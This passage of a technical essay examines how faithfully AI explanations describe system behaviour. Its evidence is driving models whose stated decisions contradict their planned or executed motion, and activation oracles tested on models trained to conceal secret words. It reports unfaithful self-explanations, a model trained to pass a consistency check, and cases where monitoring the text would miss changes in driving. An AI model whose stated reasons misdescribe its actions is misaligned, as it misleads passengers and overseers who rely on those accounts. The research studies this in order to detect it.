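Suppose a researcher thinks a group of the network's internal values encodes the colour of the traffic light. The network processes two scenes with an empty road, one with a green light and one with a red light. The researcher copies the group of values from the red-light run into the green-light run and lets the network finish. The label rule, given the same substitution, changes its answer from "drive on" to "stop". If the network's answer changes in the same way, the test counts as a match. *Interchange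 intervention accuracy* is the share of such tests that match.

This can support a much stronger claim than ordinary agreement can. It shows that the chosen values affect the output as the rule predicts, at least for the scenes tested. *PLOT* (2026) points out that high accuracy on those pairs still doesn't establish that the rule is an exact description. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) adds that the measure depends only on the simple model's output, not on its internal structure. Two rules that give the same output for every tested swap therefore receive the same score, even if they work differently.

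The score also depends heavily on the choice of swaps. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, tested compressed versions of a network that recognises handwritten digits. In each test, every internal unit kept in the compressed version had a fixed chance of having its value replaced with its value from another image. One version, which kept 256 of the 512 units in a layer, matched the original network in 99.0% of tests when that chance was 10%, but in only 68.9% when it was 50%. A label rule's score could vary in the same way, although this experiment did not test label rules. An accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher also states which inputs and swaps produced it.

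### Forced values outside the familiar range

An intervention can put a network into a state that never occurs in normal use, and the network's response may then reveal little about how it normally works. For example, forcing the decision "accelerate" at a red light would create such a state in a driving model trained only on expert data. Zhang and colleagues reduce this problem by forcing a decision only where they could construct a trajectory that carries it out from the car's current speed.

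In some concept bottleneck models, forced scores stay within the range seen in the data. According to *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), the usual practice is to set a concept's score to the 5th percentile of its observed values for "no" and the 95th for "yes". This keeps each score within its observed range, but the combination of scores can still be one that doesn't appear in the data.

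Interchange interventions have the same limitation, even though they insert values that the network itself produced, which *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) describes as a natural restriction for neural networks. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that mixing parts of two normal states can produce an abnormal one. Suppose all normal states, including (1, 0) and (0, 1), lie on or inside a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the origin, so it lies outside the circle.

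Such states can be harmless if the later layers ignore the difference, but they can also falsely confirm a hypothesis about how the network works. In one of Grant and colleagues' examples, a small network assigns an input to class A if its score is above zero. Normal members of A score 0.25 or 0.5, and members of B score 0. Adding the average difference between the classes to one member of B raises its score to 0.5, which seems to show that the network uses this difference to recognise A. But the entire score comes from a unit that is inactive for every normal input in the example, so the network reached the expected answer by a route it does not normally use.

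An abnormal state can also appear harmless in one context and change the behaviour in another. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far the altered states are from normal ones and repeating the test in different contexts. They also trained the intervention method to keep its altered states closer to normal. In a test on artificial data, this training reduced a measure of the distance from 0.032 to 0.007 without lowering accuracy. They caution that it is not guaranteed to remove hidden routes.

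### How certain the numbers are

Consecutive frames of a drive are nearly copies of each other, so 1,000 frames contain less information than 1,000 separate situations. The usual correction divides the number of frames by the *design effect*,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the average number of frames per drive and ρ is the correlation between frames from the same drive. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives an example with m = 25 and ρ = 0.1, where the design effect is 3.4. If the 1,000 cases came from 40 such drives, they would be worth about 294 independent ones. The 95% margin of error on the total gap of 21% would be about 4.7 points, compared with 2.5 for independent cases.

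The *cluster bootstrap* does not require an estimate of ρ. The evaluator draws whole drives at random, with replacement, until the sample has as many drives as the original, then recalculates all three gaps. After 1,000 or more repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives an interval for each gap. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) states the rule as "resample the cluster and never the row". Drawing individual frames would treat them as independent and make the interval too narrow.

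Interventions also create clusters, because forcing four decisions on one frame gives four results about the same scene. In a study of language models' explanations, *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) resamples the original examples and keeps all the interventions on each one together. For driving, resampling whole drives would still be safer. When comparing two systems on the same routes, the evaluator should draw the same routes for both in each repetition, as Zhang and colleagues did, because differences in route difficulty then largely cancel.

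Ordinary intervals are also valid only if the evaluator chose the number of tests in advance. Someone who checks the results repeatedly and stops when they look good will be overconfident. Asiaee describes *confidence sequences*, intervals that remain valid however often the evaluator looks. In the digit experiment, one type of confidence sequence needed 64 tests to establish that the best compressed version was at least 90% accurate under mild swaps, while a simpler type needed 1,141. Neither type shows that the accuracy measure was the right one.

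A larger sample does not correct mistakes in the program that classifies behaviour. If that program takes a car creeping forward for one that is yielding, it will create some disagreements and hide others. Checking a sample by hand gives two rates. *Sensitivity*, q₁, is the share of true disagreements that the program records as disagreements, and *specificity*, q₀, is the share of true agreements that it records as agreements. If θ is the true gap and p the observed one, then

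p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ).

The first term counts the real disagreements that the program caught, and the second counts the agreements that it mistook for disagreements. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this equation for the true rate, which gives the *Rogan–Gladen estimator*:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

Suppose the program is right 95% of the time in both respects. The total gap then falls from 21% to 0.16 / 0.90 = 17.8%, and the rule gap falls from 15% to 11.1%. The upstream gap stays at 12% because it does not involve the behaviour. Without the correction, the rule gap would have seemed larger than the upstream gap, when it was probably slightly smaller.

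The correction works badly if the program is weak. If sensitivity and specificity are both 60%, the denominator is only 0.2, so a one-point error in the observed gap becomes a five-point error in the corrected gap. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also warns that intervals can become much wider in this case.

A single interval can include both sources of uncertainty. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this when estimating how often pairs of comments on a scientific paper were similar. In each of 10,000 repetitions, it drew whole papers at random, drew new values for the classifier's sensitivity and specificity to reflect the limited number of hand-checked pairs, and then applied the correction. The same procedure would work for drives, with disagreements between label and behaviour in place of similar pairs.

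The method assumes that the classifier makes mistakes at the same rate everywhere. The paper had no hand-checked pairs for the comparison between human reviewers, and it calls the assumption plausible but untested there. The assumption would be riskier for a program that classifies driving behaviour by speed, since slow traffic is probably harder to classify than an open road. The hand-checked sample should therefore include enough cases from each type of scene to estimate their error rates separately.

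## Stated decisions and actual motion in driving models

Some driving models state a decision in words, plan a trajectory and then move the car, so researchers can compare all three at the same moment. Driving therefore provides the most direct measurements of the gap between stated decisions and actual motion.

The stated decision is an output of a model trained on labels, not a label. Comparing it with the model's actual motion tests whether wording learned from labels describes what the model does.

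### Reading a decision from a trajectory

Zhang and colleagues compared four models in the CARLA simulator and used their speed rule to sort every trajectory into STOP, SLOW, KEEP or ACCEL. The rule checks for STOP first, so a car that brakes from 8 m/s to a standstill counts as STOP rather than SLOW. A car already waiting at a light also counts as STOP. A car that slows from 8 to 7.2 m/s counts as KEEP because its speed changes by less than 1 m/s.

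The models' stated decisions also have to be mapped to the four classes. MindDrive outputs one of seven speed tokens, three of which mean maintaining a slow, moderate or fast speed and count as KEEP. SimLingo writes a commentary in phrases learned from its label templates, and Zhang and colleagues sorted all 160 action phrases into these classes. ORION has no speed token, so they asked it to describe its driving, began its answer with "You should", and checked whether "decelerate" was more likely to come next than "keep", "maintain" and "accelerate" combined. This test shows only whether ORION's language output favours yielding, which covers both STOP and SLOW.

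### Four models compared

The percentages below are the shares of frames in which the decisions differ. The figures in brackets are normalised gaps, where 1 is chance level.

| Model | Categories | Routes | Stated vs planned | Stated vs executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MindDrive | four speed decisions | 219 | 83.5% (0.95) | 69.6% (0.94) |
| SimLingo | four speed decisions | 220 | 49.3% (0.69) | 21.0% (0.41) |
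| ORION | yield or not | 219 | 23.8% (0.97) | 65.7% (1.00) |
| Commit2Drive | four speed decisions | 10 | 1.8% (0.03) | 52.4% (0.82) |

MindDrive's plan contradicted its stated decision in more than four frames out of five. ORION's rate is much lower, but it comes from two categories instead of four. With the same two categories, the gap between statement and plan is 19.8% for MindDrive and 43.4% for SimLingo. Chance accounts for almost all of ORION's agreement. Both of its outputs lean towards the same category, so they would have differed in only about 24.5% of frames even if they were unrelated. Of the three models, SimLingo has the largest raw gap on yielding but the smallest normalised gap, at 0.78.

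The difference in routes matters less. On the ten routes used for Commit2Drive, MindDrive's plan contradicted its statement in 80.1% of frames and SimLingo's in 59.6%, so easier routes do not explain Commit2Drive's 1.8%. Commit2Drive did have another advantage that the other models lacked, because its training penalises any trajectory that this same rule labels as the wrong decision. Its result shows that developers can train a model to pass the test.

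Commit2Drive's near-perfect agreement disappears once the car moves. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to replanning, since a decision stated at one step may not last beyond the next. A passenger who heard "slow down" would know what the model planned at that instant but little about what the car would do.

SimLingo has the opposite pattern. Its commentary predicts the car's motion much better than it predicts the model's own plan. On yielding, the commentary and the motion differed in 16.1% of frames, while the plan and the motion differed in 48.3%. In scenes where the car was stationary or slow, or had a red light, a stop sign or a stopped vehicle close ahead, these figures were 12.4% and 56.1%. Someone who measured only the gap between commentary and plan would have wrongly blamed the commentary, when the plan was the output that differed more from the motion.

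How often the stated decision differs from the motion also depends on the scene. In simple scenes, MindDrive's stated yield decision differed from the motion in 13.2% of frames and ORION's in 9.1%. In complex scenes, with features such as junctions, pedestrians or bad weather, these rates rose to 63.3% and 69.1%, while SimLingo's fell from 28.1% to 15.8%. A test using only simple scenes would therefore have ranked the three models in nearly the reverse order.

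### Which output was wrong

For recorded drives, the model's statement and plan can each be compared with the expert's motion. MindDrive's statement and plan conflicted in 66.4% of these frames. Only the statement differed from the expert's decision in 71% of the conflicts, only the plan did in 13%, and both did in the remaining 16%. Over all the recorded frames, the statement matched the expert 33% of the time and the plan 71%. ORION's yield decisions showed a similar pattern, with the statement matching the expert 49% of the time and the plan 80%.

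In the simulator, the most common conflict was between a stated decision to maintain speed and a plan to accelerate, which accounted for about three quarters of MindDrive's conflicts. On one route, MindDrive's stated decision in five successive frames was to maintain a slow or moderate speed, but its plans had the car accelerating throughout. The car hit a pedestrian 0.4 seconds after the last of those frames.

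ORION's language output can also contradict its detectors. Zhang and colleagues asked the model whether there was a hazard ahead and compared its answer with the detectors' output. The two disagreed in 12.9% of the frames they scored, and the language output was wrong in 84% of those disagreements. Better detectors would do little to reduce these errors, since the detectors were usually right already.

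### Forcing a different decision

When Zhang and colleagues forced each of the four decisions in turn, Commit2Drive's trajectory followed the forced decision in at least 99% of frames. MindDrive's trajectory followed it in 27% to 30% of a subset of the recorded frames and 25% to 36% of the full set, close to what a planner that ignored its decision would score.

MindDrive's design explains much of this. The speed token picks one of seven candidate trajectories, but choosing a different token makes little difference to where the car goes. In 86% of frames, all seven candidates fall into the same speed class. Candidates for different decisions end 0.51 metres apart on average, compared with 8.38 metres for Commit2Drive.

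SimLingo's trajectory followed a forced commentary in 32% of frames on average: 67% for ACCEL, 29% for STOP, 20% for KEEP and 13% for SLOW. Switching the commentary from SLOW to ACCEL raised the planned final speed by 3.1 m/s, so the commentary affects the plan, but often too little to change its class. Removing the commentary changed the planned decision in only 13.9% of frames.

The 32% may somewhat understate SimLingo's ability to follow its commentary. Zhang and colleagues left out impossible decisions for MindDrive and Commit2Drive but describe no such filter for SimLingo, so the figure may count as failures cases where the commentary says to slow down but the car is already stationary.

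Even so, SimLingo followed explicit instructions far more reliably than its own commentary. When told to stop, slow down or speed up, it planned accordingly in 94% to 100% of the frames tested, so the network can turn words into motion.

### Checking the labels themselves

MindDrive may state the wrong decision partly because it was trained on labels that stated the wrong decision. When Zhang and colleagues applied their rule to the expert's next three seconds of motion, only 40.0% of MindDrive's training labels matched the result.

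A vision-language model, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, also reviewed labels for 600 recorded frames, 150 for each decision. The model received six camera images and a list of facts from the simulator, including what the car did next. Its input did not indicate whether a label came from the original annotations or from the new ones produced by the rule. It flagged 62.5% of the original labels and 26.7% of the new ones as contradicting the car's motion.

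The second figure is better evidence about the reviewer than about the labels. The new labels come from the car's motion, so they cannot contradict it under the rule. The reviewer's prompt stated the rule's thresholds, so most of the reported contradictions were probably mistakes.

If the reviewer made false reports at the same rate on the original labels and caught every real contradiction, the true share of contradictory originals would be

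(0.625 − 0.267) / (1 − 0.267) ≈ 49%.

If the reviewer missed some contradictions, the true share would be higher. The 60% mismatch in the training labels would be consistent with the reviewer catching about 86% of them, although the two figures come from different sets of frames.

The paired results support the same conclusion. The reviewer rejected only the original label in 228 frames, only the new one in 13, and both in 147. Nearly all its false reports were therefore on frames where it also rejected the original label, perhaps because some scenes are hard for it to judge.

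The reviewer was also too strict about safety. It judged 300 proposed actions and accepted only 52.0% of the 150 that the program considered safe and legal. It also rejected all 75 actions that the program had ruled out because of a red light.

The reviewer was still useful for finding faults in the rules. An early version of the program allowed a car to keep its speed when approaching a nearby red light, and the reviewer's objections led Zhang and colleagues to forbid this. They added a rule for stop signs in the same way. The two changes altered the permitted decisions in 3.4% of the labelled training frames. But because the reviewer raised so many false alarms, its raw counts are a poor estimate of how many labels are wrong.

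### Changing the reasons

Manalu and colleagues edited longer explanations instead of single decisions. They tested ORION, AutoVLA and two versions of Nvidia's Alpamayo, R1 and 1.5, and subtracted the effect of a paraphrase each time.

For AutoVLA and ORION, deleting the reasoning text or replacing it with filler moved the trajectory by 15.65% as much as blanking the cameras, on average. Changing the text's meaning moved it by only 3.26% as much. Those planners seem to need some text but make little use of its content. Alpamayo-1.5 responded more to meaning, with effects of 14.48% to 19.46% on the same scale. These percentages compare distances, so they don't measure the reasoning's share of the decision.

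The team also checked unedited outputs in which a model stated that it would move left or right.

| Model and dataset | Ended on the stated side | Typical distance between "left" and "right" endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 7.06 m |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 | 0.01 m |

The two Alpamayo models did no better than chance, but the test may underrate them because it uses only the side on which the trajectory ends. Alpamayo's statements include small movements within a lane, such as nudging left around a parked truck. If the road curves to the right, a car can nudge left and still end up on the right. AutoVLA's endpoints are so far apart that many of its statements probably concern full turns, which are much easier to score.

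When Manalu and colleagues removed an object from the scene, AutoVLA and the Alpamayo models stopped mentioning it in their explanations, so the text did change with the scene. But the new trajectory did not always match the manoeuvre stated in the new explanation.

In *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?*, Mayumu, Deng and Mukala (2026) reached nearly the opposite result on steering. They ran Alpamayo-R1 three times on each of 100 clips from the dataset Manalu and colleagues had used to test it. Statements about keeping the lane or nudging sideways always matched the trajectory, while 37.9% of stated stops and 31.0% of stated decelerations did not. They identified the statements by keywords and used a different test for sideways movement, so the model's apparent weakness depends partly on how researchers score it. The paper's average consistency of 0.483 out of 1 is hard to interpret because it is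 lower than the match rate for any of these types of statement.

They then blurred and partly covered the front camera image. In 14.3% of the valid runs, the trajectory changed and the explanation stayed the same, so anyone monitoring the text would have missed the change. In 83.4%, both changed, which the paper classes as faithful. That seems generous, because in 88 of the 100 clips the explanation had already varied between runs that differed only in their random seed, so many of the explanations might have changed anyway.

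The words of an explanation can also affect a trajectory independently of their meaning. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) took an explanation that ORION had written before braking and inserted it throughout a drive on an empty road. This shortened the predicted path by an average of 0.437 metres. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.429 metres, and repeating the single word "depicts" shortened it by 0.846 metres.

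Before these interventions, ORION had seemed the most consistent of the three models in that study. Its stated action was compatible with its driving in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the scene and distance. That measure can count several actions as compatible and does not correct for chance, which helps explain why Zhang and colleagues found ORION's agreement so close to random.

Alpamayo-1.5 scored lower on compatibility but responded to the meaning of the text. On an empty road, text about a pedestrian shortened its predicted two-second path by 0.346 metres, and text telling it to accelerate lengthened the path by 0.083 metres. When the researchers kept inserting text about a stopped car, the vehicle Alpamayo was driving had travelled 20.1 metres less than normal after 5.9 seconds. The simulator looks unlike the real roads on which Alpamayo trained, and Nguyen and colleagues caution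 that this probably makes the model rely more on text than it usually would.

### Functional and faithful reasoning

Reasoning can improve driving without describing how the model drives. Foutter and colleagues call reasoning *functional* if it improves performance, whether or not it is faithful. ORION's shuffled text shows how reasoning might be functional without being faithful, since words can affect a trajectory through something other than their meaning.

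Foutter and colleagues first examined whether better driving brings better reasoning. They compared Alpamayo's outputs on 200 driving samples before and after reinforcement learning. An annotator judged whether each explanation fitted the scene, and the researchers separately measured how far each trajectory was from the expert's.

Reinforcement learning improved the sideways accuracy of the trajectories most reliably when the annotator preferred the new explanation. But accuracy also improved when the annotator preferred the old explanation or when both were equally poor. The researchers call the connection between explanation quality and accuracy inconclusive, which seems right for 200 samples divided into six groups.

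They then trained a critic, Pinocchio, to carry out their five consistency checks, which run from the scene description to the trajectory.

Pinocchio was trained on 40,000 examples, some deliberately corrupted. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, labelled each check as consistent or inconsistent. On a sample of 100, Gemini's labels matched the majority label from four human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the check. Pinocchio's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on consistent and inconsistent examples) ranged from 78% to 94% on held-out examples.

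The researchers trained a driving model using Pinocchio's scores as a reward and compared it with models trained on other rewards. All the models below started from the same version, which had only learned to imitate annotated examples. The training data came from the United States, and the test used about 20,000 scenes from Germany.

| Further training | Average trajectory error | Passed every check | Trajectory fits justification |
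|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.12 m | 27.7% | 43.2% |
| Reward for accurate trajectories | 4.17 m | 43.4% | 59.1% |
| Reward for matching the reference reasoning | 4.28 m | 57.5% | 64.8% |
| Reward for accuracy and Pinocchio's score | 4.32 m | 61.4% | 71.1% |

Pinocchio raised consistency by 18 points over training for accuracy alone, but its trajectory error was slightly larger. It beat the reward for matching reference reasoning by only about 4 points, and did worse than that reward on the two checks that involve the scene description. Gemini also graded this test, so the model may have learned to meet Gemini's particular standards as well as the general standard of consistency.

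A last experiment added hazards, such as fires and falling cyclists, to 66 camera images. The model trained with Pinocchio gave an appropriate explanation and a matching trajectory in five scenes (7.6%), compared with three (4.6%) for Alpamayo-1.5. Foutter and colleagues describe this two-scene difference as a 1.6-fold improvement. Every model failed in nearly all the scenes.

A model can pass all five checks without using its text, so only an intervention could show whether training with the critic made the reasoning more faithful as well as more consistent.

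### How far the labels are to blame

MindDrive's stated decisions provide the strongest case against the labels. Its training labels matched the expert's motion 40.0% of the time, and the model's own statements matched the expert's motion 33% of the time on other recordings. A model that had copied its labels perfectly would have done only slightly better. However, the mismatch does not show that a faulty assumption about upstream outputs caused the bad labels, because labels that described a different stretch of time would also fail to match.

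Bad labels could also have taught MindDrive's planner to ignore the decision, since a decision that rarely fits the motion barely helps predict it. But better labels are not enough, because the version of Commit2Drive trained on the expert's decisions alone had accurate labels and its plan still contradicted its stated decision in 25.0% of frames, compared with 2.0% for the full version.

Gemini wrote the training annotations for Foutter and colleagues' starting model after seeing the recorded car's path and speed, so the stated manoeuvres should have fitted the motion fairly well. After training on these annotations, the model still produced trajectories that did not match its stated manoeuvre in about 40% of the German scenes.

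SimLingo is the best evidence that training matters separately from architecture, because the same network follows instructions but its commentary has little effect on how it drives. Its developers trained it on several possible instructions for the same scene, each with its own trajectory. They did not do this for the commentary, so the model could learn to drive from the scene alone. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) found a similar shortcut in other driving models. According to Manalu and colleagues' summary of its results, planning stayed strong without written reasoning or even images, but got worse without the background information supplied as text.

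Architecture probably matters more for ORION. Its planner receives a compressed internal signal instead of the words, so correcting the words in its training data would not guarantee that the trajectory reflected their meaning.

The effect of later training is harder to isolate. In the *VLADriveBench* tests, inserted text affected Alpamayo-1.5 three to five times as much as Alpamayo-R1. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to the reinforcement learning that version 1.5 received, but they also report that version 1.5 has a stronger underlying model and more training data. Manalu and colleagues say the two versions differ only in later training. If Nguyen and colleagues are right about the other changes, the comparison cannot show how much reinforcement learning contributed.

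Labels account for less of the gap between statement and motion in Commit2Drive, where it was 52.4%, than in the other models. Commit2Drive's statements nearly always matched its plans, so most of the gap arose when the model replanned. Measuring how much labels contribute to the gap in the other models would require retraining one of them on corrected labels with everything else unchanged, which none of these studies did.

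## What the gap does to the credibility of explanations

Some developers train a separate model, an *explainer*, to describe what another system did and why. If they train it on ideal labels, they usually test it on held-out ideal labels too. An explainer that matches 95% of those has learned to predict what the label rule would give. That score doesn't show that its explanations match what the system did, because neither the training nor the test used any record of it.

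This circular scoring may matter most when something goes wrong. An ideal label assumes correct upstream outputs, so it is probably least reliable where an upstream layer failed, and people are most likely to want an explanation after a failure. Both claims hold up fairly well, but each has exceptions.

### A perfect score for the wrong description

In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, the upstream gap was 12%, the rule gap was 15% and the total gap was 21%. Suppose that system had three explainers, each of which did its job without error.

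| What the explainer outputs | Matches the ideal label | Matches the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| The ideal label | 100% | 79% |
| The rule applied to the actual upstream outputs | 88% | 85% |
| What the system did | 79% | 100% |

A test against ideal labels ranks the three explanations in reverse order of how well they describe the system's behaviour, so a developer who relied on it would choose the worst one.

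Most explainers make errors of their own. Let E be the share of cases in which the explainer's output differs from the ideal label, and M the total gap. The share of cases in which the explainer misdescribes the behaviour lies between |M − E| and M + E, by the same reasoning that related the three gaps. If M is 21% and E is 5%, that share is between 16% and 26%. If M is unknown, the explainer's 95% agreement with the ideal labels puts no useful limit on how often it misdescribes the behaviour, so the developer has to measure the system at some point.

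Circular scoring doesn't make an explainer's output false, though. What an explainer learns depends on the information it receives. If it receives the camera image, it can learn to detect traffic lights, and in the missed-light case it would give the red light as the reason. If it receives only the detector's output, it has no information about the light, so it will probably cite the vehicle ahead. That is the true reason, but the test will count it as a mistake.

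Restricting an explainer's input can make it more faithful while lowering its score. But the restricted explainer may still add details that its input doesn't contain. For example, if cars that stop near a junction usually face a red light, training on ideal labels rewards mentioning the light even when the detector reported none.

### Explanations of failures

The same 1,000 cases support the second part of the argument. In the 120 cases where an upstream error changed the label, the ideal label matched the behaviour 30 times, or 25%. In the other 880, it matched 760 times, or 86%.

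The size of this difference depends on the decision layer. If there are only two labels and an upstream error has changed the recomputed label, the ideal label matches the behaviour only when the layer breaks its rule. A layer that follows its rule in 95% of these cases therefore makes the ideal label wrong in 95% of them. The more reliably a layer follows its rule, the worse the ideal label describes what happens after an upstream error. This doesn't apply to a layer that ignores the detector and works from the camera image, because the detector's mistakes don't affect it.

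The labels also sometimes misstated the system's behaviour when the upstream outputs were right. Of the 210 disagreements between label and behaviour, 120 occurred where the ideal and recomputed labels agreed. The disagreement rate was lower in these cases, but there were many more of them.

If the labels contain only decisions and the rule always gives the correct one, the label is wrong whenever the system decides wrongly. An explainer that reproduces the label will then justify a decision the car didn't take. Developers can prevent this by including the car's actual decision in the explainer's input, but ideal labels still provide no examples of mistakes to learn from. If the car misses a red light and drives on, for example, the explainer may well give a reason that accompanied driving on in the training labels, such as a clear road or a green light. "The road is clear" would be close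 to what the detector reported. But if the explainer said "The light is green", it would misstate both the actual light and the detector's output, and a user would have little reason to doubt it.

### Planted patterns in synthetic data

Researchers who test explanation methods have argued over a similar problem, which is particularly clear for *graph neural networks*. These networks process data made of nodes and links. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) describes the 2019 test of GNNExplainer, the first explanation method made specifically for them. A program generated random graphs and planted small patterns in them that determined the correct answers. A network learned to give those answers, and the explanation method did well if it picked out the planted pattern.

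The planted pattern is like an ideal label, since it records what ought to matter. Faber and colleagues objected in 2021 that the network may not use it. For instance, if graphs with the pattern always have more links than graphs without it, a network could get every answer right by counting links. An explanation method that correctly reported this would then score badly, while one that looked for unusual patterns without examining the network could score well.

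*The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* calls this difficulty the blame problem, because either the explanation or the model may be responsible for a low score. The paper finds it in several other kinds of test. In one, the evaluator removes the parts of a picture that an explanation marks as important and checks whether the prediction changes. In the paper's example, an explanation marks the body of a bird in a photograph, and the classifier still predicts a bird after the body is removed. This could be because the explanation is bad or because the classifier is unreliable on a picture with a hole in it. Comparing explanations with human reasoning has the same weakness, since people and models may solve a task differently.

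The paper prefers to test explanation methods on models simple enough to read. In logistic regression, the model adds up each feature's value multiplied by a weight, and the total determines the prediction. The contribution of feature m to one prediction is

λₘ = wₘ × xₘ,

where w is the weight and x the value. With weights of 2 and −1 and values of 0.5 and 3, the contributions are 1 and −3. The second feature matters more for this prediction, although the first has the larger weight. An explanation that disagrees with these numbers is wrong, and nobody can blame the model. The drawback is that developers want explanations for complicated models, and a method that explains logistic regression correctly may still fail on a deep network.

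Miró-Nicolau and colleagues compared nine explanation methods on three kinds of data. Their removal method takes the ground truth from the trained network itself. The scores below measure how much of the true importance an explanation captures, and 1 is perfect.

| Data | Best method | Worst method |
|---|---|---|
| Bird silhouettes | DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients, 0.380 | LIME, 0.293 |
| Outlines of the silhouettes, as time series | RISE, 0.522 | KernelSHAP, 0.007 |
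| Rows of three numbers | Gradient, 0.980 | LIME, 0.560 |

This approach works even if the model performs poorly. The time-series classifier had an F1 score of only 0.63, but its ground truth is still valid because it records what the classifier responded to, whether or not the response was correct.

The near-perfect score in the last row deserves some suspicion. For the rows of numbers, the researchers lowered one value by a hundredth of its range and recorded the change in the output. The Gradient method calculates how quickly the output changes as each value changes, which is almost the same quantity. Its score therefore shows that two ways of computing a slope agree, and a larger change to the input might have favoured a different method. Taking the ground truth from the model removes one assumption, but the scores still depend on how the researchers chose to change the input.

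Chaszczewicz also describes a kind of test that takes much less work and needs no ground truth. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) examined methods that highlight the pixels behind an image classifier's prediction. In one test they replaced the classifier's weights with random ones, and in another they trained it on random labels. Only two of the methods fully passed both tests. Most of the others produced much the same picture for a handwritten zero whether the classifier had learned to recognise digits or was no better than chance.

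A developer could test a label-trained explainer the same way, by connecting it to an untrained decision layer. If it still explains that the car stops because the light is red, it is describing the scene rather than the layer's decision. Failing the test doesn't prove that an explainer never uses the system, since Chaszczewicz reports later work showing that the outcome also depends on the network and the task. But if an explainer is trained and scored only on ideal labels, no one might notice that it would fail.

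### Training a model to read activations

As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called *activations*. Researchers have trained other language models to describe activations in words, which requires examples of activations paired with correct descriptions. Nobody can look up what an activation means, so researchers usually infer its description from the text the first model was processing.

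In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained such an explainer on about a million examples. They ran a *target model* on some text and saved its activations from a layer a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the network. They then put a question to a second copy of the model, the *oracle*, with placeholder symbols in the prompt. At each placeholder, they added a saved activation v to the oracle's own activation h, rescaled to the same length:

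h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖.

Further training taught the oracle to answer the question from this input. The answers came from three sources.

The first was a set of conversations in which a hidden instruction, the *system prompt*, told the model to adopt a certain manner. A question might be "What is the assistant's tone?", with the answer inferred from the instruction. The second was seven existing classification datasets turned into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review is positive or a statement is true. In the third, the oracle had to reproduce up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the ones whose activations it received.

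The first two kinds of answer are ideal labels. An instruction to be formal gives the label "formal" even if the target model misread it. The answer to "Is this statement true?" comes from the dataset, so it records whether the statement is true, not whether the target model represents it as true. If the model has the fact wrong, training rewards the oracle for describing a belief the model doesn't have. The third kind rests on a weaker assumption. The neighbouring text is certainly correct, but the activation may not contain enough information to recover it.

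Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on better evidence than they trained them on. In one test, they used 20 models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without stating it. The word was absent from the prompt, and the models' hints showed that they had learned it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, against 4% for the best earlier method that examines a model's internals. For models that secretly followed a coded instruction, the figures were 59% and 52%. The oracles had not been trained on activations from models altered in this way, so they evidently learned something more general from the assumed labels than how to repeat a prompt.

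An oracle that finds a secret word 21% of the time is wrong about four times in five, and a user can't tell from its answer whether it is right. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the oracles often guess wrongly and never learned to express uncertainty. The labels may be part of the reason, because if every training question has a definite answer, the oracle is never trained to say that the activation doesn't show one.

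### Reading the model or reading the prompt

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) asked in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* whether such explainers learn anything from activations that they couldn't have learned from the prompt. They began with a test from earlier studies, in which the target model reads text about a subject, such as the United States, and the explainer has to name a related fact, such as the currency, from the activations. For comparison, they gave the prompt and the question to an ordinary copy of the same model, which received no activations.

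| Model | Trained explainer, from activations | Ordinary model, from the text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.61 | 0.68 |

The figures are average accuracy across six kinds of fact. Since the ordinary model did at least as well, a good score on this test is not evidence that an explainer reveals anything about the target model beyond what it read.

Li and colleagues also showed how an explainer could succeed without interpreting the activations. They trained a separate model to reconstruct the prompt from the activations of one layer, then had an ordinary Llama answer from the reconstructed text. This method again scored about 0.64, averaged over the six kinds of fact. The explainer could be doing something similar internally, recovering the prompt and then answering from its own knowledge, though the experiment doesn't show that it does.

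To separate what the two models had learned, the researchers invented people with a country of origin and favourite foods, sports and so on, and trained only the target model on these biographies. In the first version, the facts fitted stereotypes about the names. The trained explainer named the right country 72% of the time, although an ordinary model with no information about these people was right 36% of the time from the names alone. In the second version, they shuffled the facts among the people, and the explainer's score for countries fell to 3%. Its answers matched the original, stereotypical facts better than the ones the target model had learned. In the third version, they made up both the names and the facts, and the explainer scored zero on every question.

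The reverse experiment is the most worrying for anyone who relies on these explanations. The explainer had learned the made-up facts and the target model had not, yet the explainer gave the "right" answer in 12% to 45% of cases, depending on the question. Li and colleagues argue that an explainer that faithfully described the target would have scored zero. That is a little too strict, because the dataset seems to have had at most ten options per question, and an explainer that knew the options could have guessed some answers correctly, but every correct answer was still a fact that the target model had never encountered.

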